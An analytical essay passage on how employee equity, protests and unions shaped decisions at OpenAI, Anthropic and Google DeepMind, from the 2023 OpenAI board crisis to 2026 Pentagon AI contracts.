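Murati's testimony suggests that fear of collapse mattered even to people who distrusted Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence against him but wanted him to remain chief executive. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Sutskever also told the court that he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". Loyalty to Altman cannot explain why Sutskever signed, although it may explain why others did.

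In an interview quoted by Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said many employees had supported Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people and "were really afraid of what might happen to them". Toner lost her position in the dispute and had reason to prefer this explanation to the idea that staff had rejected her judgement. But Wccftech, drawing on the Business Insider interviews, also reported that some employees felt pressure to sign.

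The pressure to sign would have grown as the list lengthened. The last holdouts may have been more exposed than the first signers, who take the greatest risk on an ordinary petition. When 500 employees had signed, about 270 had not. By Monday night only 23 had not, and Altman, who might soon be their boss again, could find out who they were.

Fear of collapse and the board's silence best explain why the letter won almost unanimous support, since both affected staff with equity stakes of every size. Money probably intensified the fear and gave the most senior people a reason to organise. These motives are hard to separate because a collapse would have destroyed the employees' wealth and their work.

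*Amoral Drift* suggests changing the incentive by making the number of shares employees receive depend on whether the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and the result could determine millions of dollars of pay. If OpenAI's board had measured it in 2023, staff would have had a reason to care about the board's opinion, but also another reason to replace the directors. The chapter therefore favors an outside referee. It also notes that such grants typically last three years, while some dangers might take much longer to appear.

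### What OpenAI's founders owned and did

Sutskever owned far more of the company than an ordinary researcher, yet he led the effort to remove Altman. He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, which was about 0.8% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time. Applying the founders' 2026 ownership percentages to the $86 billion valuation gives a rough idea of their stakes in 2023, although new shares and later grants will have changed those percentages.

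| Founder | Reported stake in May 2026 | Same fraction at $86 billion | What he did in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Nearly $30 billion | About $3 billion | Resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal |
| Ilya Sutskever | About $7 billion | About $700 million | Voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter for his return |
| Sam Altman | No direct stake | Nothing | Sought to return as chief executive |

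Sutskever was asked in a deposition whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, and he answered, "I was not concerned." This is evidence that a large stake does not always keep people loyal to management. But he had not foreseen the employees' revolt, so he may not have realised how much of his wealth he was putting at risk. He changed sides once the danger to the company became clear.

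Brockman's resignation is also hard to explain by money alone. He quit within hours of Altman's firing, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and with no assurance that OpenAI would recover. His loyalty to Altman and his financial interest in Altman's return may both have influenced what he did next.

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its founding purpose to enrich themselves. Much more about Brockman's finances came out in court. He testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). He had promised the nonprofit $100,000 when it was founded, but never gave it.

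OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Brockman's stake was worth 20,000 times as much.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to show that the prospect of wealth had influenced Brockman from the start. He read from a private journal in which Brockman had considered whether to escape Musk's control and turn OpenAI into a business. Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge's order sending the case to trial dated the entry to September 2017, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) also dates it to 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates it to August 2018, but the earlier date fits better because Musk left the board in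 2018.

Brockman replied that the entry was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", as quoted in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. He testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission. When Molo asked why he had not given $29 billion to the nonprofit, Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported that he had invested in several companies that signed large deals with OpenAI.

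The journal shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while he considered how OpenAI should be organised, but the same entry describes a chance "to get out from Elon", so it doesn't establish that wealth decided the matter. Musk's lawyers also chose the passages that suited their case, and Musk owned a competing AI company. Still, Brockman wrote the entry about two years before OpenAI created its for-profit arm and gave him a stake in it. Equity can therefore create a conflict of interest for a decision-maker who doesn't yet own any but expects to.

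On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims without ruling on whether his accusations were true, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

### A chief executive without equity

Altman has led OpenAI without any direct stake in it. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it said he would receive none (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). In February 2026, Fore still put his equity at zero and his salary at about $76,000. Dina (2026) reported in October, in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, that Altman had explained his lack of equity to *Vanity Fair* and said that if the share price dropped, "then it falls".

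However, Altman has had indirect interests in OpenAI's success. He once owned a "quite insignificant" stake through a venture capital fund, according to Fortune (2025). His other investments are a larger concern. After OpenAI filed draft papers for a public offering, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) predicted closer scrutiny of conflicts between Altman's personal investments and OpenAI's business. An executive who owns part of a supplier can profit when OpenAI buys more from it, even without owning OpenAI shares. Altman withdrew from approving one such deal, with Reddit, though he later helped to calm the negotiations.

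Even allowing for these investments, Altman's record does not fit a simple rule that people without equity show more restraint, because he has led OpenAI as it changed from a research group into one of the world's most valuable companies. Power, fame or a sincere belief in the mission could motivate a leader to expand a company as strongly as stock does, so removing a chief executive's equity might not make that person more cautious.

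Having no stock may nevertheless have made it easier for Altman to delay OpenAI's public offering. He put it on hold in September 2026, saying the company should give priority to safety and alignment, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. The delay left staff, unlike Altman, waiting for the company to arrange sales of their shares. Poor market conditions could also have justified waiting, so the delay is weak evidence that he put safety ahead of money.

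### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's founders owned a great deal of stock when they refused a government demand. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk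 Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. By then Anthropic had spent months litigating over restrictions it could have dropped.

The government can also harm the company in other ways. Sherwood News reported that in June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, and that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Officials cited national security, and the *Wall Street Journal* traced the order to security weaknesses that Amazon's researchers had found. The report does not show that the order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute.

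At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, a 10% fall in the company's value would have cost each co-founder about $2 billion. Their shares were worth less when the dispute with the Pentagon began, but they still had thousands of times more money at risk than an ordinary employee. If a large stake reliably made people give in, the co-founders should have been among the first to accept the Pentagon's terms.

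The refusal may not have cost them any money. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled during 2026. Growth in its business could have hidden any damage from the refusal, but it could also have helped the company by attracting researchers and customers who wanted firm limits. Owning shares discourages a decision only if the owner expects it to lower the share price, and an owner who expected the refusal to help the company would have had a financial reason to refuse.

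It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic's employees influenced the decision. The founders say they share the concern about AI's risks that draws many people to the company. If both groups wanted the same limits, the refusal doesn't show whether staff could have forced it on executives who disagreed. Minutes of internal discussions, or a staff survey taken before the decision, would be better evidence.

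### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

OpenAI, whose chief executive had no equity, made the opposite choice and accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms for classified work, as Lovely reported. The contrast suggests that a founder's stake is a poor predictor of whether a company will resist. It does not show that equity makes leaders more principled, because the companies have different leaders and histories, and OpenAI decided knowing what the government was prepared to do to a supplier that refused.

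Not all of OpenAI's staff approved, and some joined Google employees in signing an open letter in 2026. But no revolt on the scale of the one in 2023 is known to have followed. To match it, about 3,900 of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in early 2026 would have had to threaten to leave.

Many of the conditions that produced the 2023 letter were missing. Investors had no reason to help staff give up a government customer, and the agreement did not threaten to wipe out anyone's stock. After what had happened to Anthropic, staff could even have seen opposing the agreement as a financial risk. They also had less reason to agree, since AI professionals have differed widely in surveys about military work.

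The workforce had changed too. At most 770 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees had been there when the staff defeated the board in November 2023. Employees who objected to the Pentagon agreement could look for work at Anthropic, which had refused similar terms and could also offer stock. Moving would let them act on their principles at little financial cost, but each departure would leave OpenAI with one fewer critic on its staff.

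## Google from Project Maven to classified military work

Google's employees can usually sell vested shares within days, so someone who quits over a military contract can live on the proceeds immediately. This was true both in 2018, when protests led Google to give up a Pentagon contract, and in 2026, when it signed a broader one despite protests. So the form of employees' equity cannot by itself explain why Google gave way only in 2018.

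### What staff won in 2018

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Belfield reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project in April. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* gives a higher figure, probably because more employees signed later. Managers at first refused to give in, and several employees resigned, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and Palantir took over the work. That month Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

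Google only had to let the Maven contract expire, which is easier than breaking one. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google may have given up only a small chance of winning that much larger contract, because it still lacked the air gap that nine of its engineers had refused to build.

In August 2018 Google staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company had been developing in secret. They wrote another open letter, and a senior scientist, Jack Poulson, quit over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". The American government also wanted the project stopped, and the vice-president, Mike Pence, had called on Google to drop it. Google eventually cancelled it.

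Two employees circulating the Dragonfly letter warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They were right that each victory left managers free to propose the next project.

Google's largest employee protest of 2018 was over sexual harassment. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day, and helped to end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. At least five times as many people joined the walkout as signed the Maven letter, so even that year military work did not move most of the workforce to protest.

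### DeepMind's promises

DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out military work before they became Google employees. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, explains that they did so because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. Google accepted one and also agreed that no army would use DeepMind's technology.

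The founders gave up half of what they could have earned in return for those promises, which is stronger evidence of principle than any survey answer. But they lost most of their power to enforce the terms when they sold the company. The ethics board met only once, in 2015. Google refused the founders' bid for independence in 2017 and gave them and their staff higher salaries and larger stock awards.

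A year later the founders, DeepMind itself and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The founders signed despite their new stock, but the pledge required no sacrifice from them at the time because Google was already backing away from military work.

In February 2025 Demis Hassabis and another Google executive announced new AI principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. When asked whether this was a compromise to keep pursuing advanced AI, Hassabis said no, pointed to geopolitical uncertainty, and said that companies needed to work with governments. He may well have believed this, but it also suited Google's business, and nothing he has said in public shows whether that influenced his answer.

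### What changed inside Google

A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the project. The closures made it harder for staff in different offices to find one another.

Google also became more willing to fire employees. In 2024, employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 50 of the protesters. According to Abdalla, companies also began to write contracts so that pressure from workers could not end them. Abdalla thinks these clauses and the harsher treatment of protesters partly explain why campaigns now succeed less often.

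Abdalla (2025) counted 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft and found a similar turning point, with actions peaking in the late 2010s. He searched an archive of national papers and more than 80 regional and local sources and found 11,859 articles. Screening by title cut these to 1,201, and two people read each of those in full. They drew the count from the 154 articles that described workers taking political or social action.

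There were 33 anonymous leaks, 33 quiet internal protests, such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Before 2015 the newspapers mostly reported lawsuits and leaks. After that, petitions became common, and public protests and resignations began to appear. Google's staff were more active than Microsoft's, and protests about Palestine were more than twice as common as other protests about war.

The count only roughly measures how much people protested, because a letter with 4,000 signatures and one scientist's resignation each count once. The total could fall while the number of protesters rose. The search ended in March 2025, before the largest disputes over the Pentagon's use of AI. It covered what workers did but not whether they got what they wanted.

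Abdalla also asked current and recent employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests to rank 37 kinds of action by risk and impact. They generally considered riskier actions more effective, and they ranked strikes near the top on both measures. They ranked resignation as the second-riskiest group of actions but placed it in the lower half for impact. They thought quitting in open protest achieved much more than quitting quietly and was only slightly riskier. Only five people completed the exercise, so the rankings reflect the views of a few experienced activists.

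### The letters and the contract of 2026

In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. In April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

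The April letter made a broader demand than the joint letter and at first attracted fewer people from Google, as one would expect from surveys showing that AI professionals accept some military work and reject other kinds. But the April letter had little time to circulate before Google signed, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures a week later. By then the signatories were asking Google to reverse its decision.

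The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It includes a statement that the military "should not" use the model for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Lawyers who have studied the wording think it places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards if they blocked a lawful use the government wanted. He thought OpenAI's agreement gave a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

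OpenAI had signed about two months earlier and faced a much louder reaction. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's staff had no such help from customers. Many did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

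### Alex Turner's campaign

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of trying to stop the agreement from inside the company. Turner, a research scientist, began in January by looking for a way to end Google's cloud contracts with American immigration agencies. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use of their models, he switched to opposing that.

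He decided early on that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care if ten very hard-to-replace people did, or even one. This fits the earlier illustrative figures, in which replacing an ordinary engineer cost $1 million and losing a key researcher cost $100 million, so losing 100 engineers would cost about as much as losing one key researcher.

The star Turner chose was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and publicly criticised mass surveillance. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition asking him to fight for them, most of them within a day or two. Several senior employees privately told Turner that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

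Turner avoided making the plan depend on a larger group. Managers could break up a coalition, he reasoned, by offering a few of its senior members a retention bonus of perhaps $15 million each. Suppose ten key researchers threaten to leave, and losing them would cost Google $1 billion. If three accept the bonus, Google has spent $45 million, and the other seven still object but no longer know whom they can rely on. Turner does not report that Google made any such offer.

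In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories. The *New York Times* reported that the signatures added to the doubts about relying on Google among some officials, who remembered it dropping Maven. The campaign may therefore have delayed the agreement by making officials more wary, even though it did not persuade Google.

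Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer. The terms would have ruled out untargeted profiling and weapons that choose targets without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and if managers overrode its advice, all AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect an answer in months. Google signed within weeks, after senior managers had spent March assuring him that it would not.

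The final contract has no binding limits, so Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to resign. He may be right, but Dean may also have made the threat and Google may have feared the government more than losing him. Turner does not describe what Dean said to him in private, and the policy staff have not given their side. Dean left in August, and Turner praised him for honouring the pledge while acknowledging that no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

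Turner notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. An internal review can apparently still block a project that is plainly a weapon, but reviewers have much less to examine when a customer buys a general-purpose model and keeps its uses secret.

### How many people signed

Alphabet reported about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and roughly 190,000 at the end of 2025. The table compares the number of signatures with each company's size.

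| Letter | Signatures | Approximate workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 85,000 | 3.5% to 4.7% |
| Joint letter, 2026: Google | Nearly 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Joint letter, 2026: OpenAI | Over 100 | 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Against classified work, 2026 | 600, later about 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |

On these figures, Google's employees were seven to fifteen times as likely to sign the Maven letter in 2018 as the letter in April 2026. Rounding can't explain a fall this large, but the figures probably exaggerate the change in opinion. The Maven letter circulated for weeks, and employees could discuss it freely on internal forums, while many employees in 2026 had not heard of that year's letter or the contract.

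The share of the whole workforce that signed is also a poor measure of leverage, because most of Alphabet's employees do not build AI models. If the 250 people who signed Turner's petition came from a group of 5,000 researchers, 5% of the group signed, about the same as the company-wide rate at Google in 2018, though the group's real size may be quite different. A few hundred signatures from the people who make Gemini could worry managers more than several thousand from elsewhere in the company. The higher rate at OpenAI may reflect a larger share of researchers in its workforce.

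### Who left

Very few people resigned. Turner, whose last day was 9 June according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement by July. That person, René Mayrhofer, was a director responsible for Android platform security and declared that management had "lost its moral compass". *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported on 12 June that Mayrhofer had decided to leave. Mayrhofer was senior but did not work on the models that the Pentagon wanted.

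Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the contract and later published an essay arguing that trust is no substitute for governance. He criticized his employer publicly but had not resigned by July, when Turner described him as a current employee.

Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the Pentagon contract broke. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

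None of these departures ended a contract, but Liguori published the clause that barred staff from ever criticising DeepMind, and Google began to retreat from it. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers more cautious about opposing the union.

The amount of unvested stock the three gave up is unknown. Turner could have recovered some or all of his loss, since researchers who move between leading AI companies often receive large bonuses. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his account. He therefore bore a loss that many departing researchers avoid, though he does not discuss how much his savings helped him do so.

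### The union and the right to refuse

In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of asking Google to recognise a union. Recognition would oblige the company to negotiate with the union as the staff's representative. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) makes clear that only existing members voted, so the 98% does not show how many of their colleagues agreed. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true only in the sense that the staff as a whole had not voted.

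The CWU and a second union, Unite, wanted to represent DeepMind's London staff, whom Fortune put at about 1,000 and Steinhorn later at 1,200. Their supporters want Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

On 20 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. This began a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise them. The committee must first accept the application and decide which employees the union would represent, and can then order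 a ballot.

On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote "soon" and that the union needed more votes in favour than against. If 601 of the 1,200 staff voted, just meeting the organisers' hopes for turnout, 301 people, or about a quarter of the office, could win recognition for everyone. Managers might reasonably doubt that so few people could sustain a strike.

Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, including the one at King's Cross. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. This access does not oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect.

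Even if the unions clearly won the ballot, workers might not gain a right to refuse work. A union that wins recognition through the committee can require an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but nothing else unless the employer agrees. In a May statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google had already described the unions' request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". The unions would have to use their leverage over those subjects, or threaten to strike, to get Google to discuss military contracts.

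A right to refuse would also be difficult to define. Under a narrow right, an engineer could easily decline to install Gemini on a classified network. That would spare the engineer's conscience, but Google could find someone else to do the work. People who improve the model as a whole have no separate military task to turn down. A right broad enough to cover their work could stop a project, but Google is unlikely to agree to it, because a researcher could then refuse to improve the company's main AI product while still receiving full pay and vesting stock.

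The narrow version, a right to avoid weapons projects, would not have answered Liguori's objection. She had come to believe that racing to build this kind of AI would do harm, and she was not asking for a transfer.

### Why protests worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The change in politics probably mattered most. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without expecting the government to punish it. By April 2026 its managers had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Turner had warned colleagues that Google was also exposed through its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it.

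Alphabet lost $225 billion in one day in June, about 5% of its value, which implies a total value of roughly $4.5 trillion. If managers thought that defying the government would reduce that value by even 0.5%, they would expect to lose $22.5 billion. If each key departure cost $100 million, 225 irreplaceable people would have to leave before giving way to staff became the cheaper choice. The fear of defying the government may have been exaggerated, since Anthropic's valuation rose after its refusal, but Google's managers could not have been sure of that in April.

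The value of the military contracts explains less. The Next Web describes the 2026 agreement as larger than Maven, but Google gave up a chance at the $10 billion JEDI contract in 2018. The amount of other business that the government could threaten had grown much more.

Contract design better explains why the 2026 decision will be hard to reverse than why Google made it. Turner and the signatories of the joint letter objected before there was a contract to break, when it should have been easiest for Google to change course. The broad wording may still have weakened the opposition, because "any lawful purpose" gave staff nothing as concrete to refuse as Maven's drone footage.

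Retaliation and secrecy help explain why fewer people signed. The dismissals of 2024 showed that people could lose their jobs for protesting, and closing the internal forums made it harder to gather support. But Google fired those people after sit-ins, which are much more disruptive than signing a letter. More signatures would not necessarily have changed the result. When 4,000 people opposed Maven, Google could leave the project and lose little, and the same number might have failed in 2026.

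Staff were also divided about what to oppose. In July, 191 people at Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement on slowing AI development, compared with nearly 1,000 who had signed the joint letter on military uses. At OpenAI, 330 signed the July statement and just over 100 signed the joint letter. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States worried more about human extinction than about contracts with war departments, which fits the OpenAI figures. If staff at different companies have different priorities, they will find it hard to make every supplier refuse the same contract.

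Equity is the hardest explanation to test, because Google paid its staff in easily sold stock throughout. Its shares have risen several-fold since 2018, so long-serving employees who kept theirs have more money to fall back on than before. If that were enough to produce resistance, protest should have grown. Dean, who joined when Google had about 30 employees, could surely have afforded to leave in April, but he stayed until August.

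Stock may have had more influence through the risk of dismissal. Suppose an engineer has $500,000 in unvested shares. If the chance of being fired for signing a letter rose from 0.1% in 2018 to 2% in 2026, the expected loss on the same shares would have risen from $500 to $10,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and most signatories appear to have kept their jobs. But a company that fires a few protesters can make its employees' equity a stronger deterrent without granting more of it.

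Stock may also have left Google's staff poorly prepared for a harder dispute. Steinhorn attributes the weakness of unions in technology partly to high pay and stock options, which gave employees little reason to organise. Google's staff could win without a union in 2018 because the company was willing to give way. When it no longer was, they relied on letters, a few resignations and a union that Google had not yet recognised.
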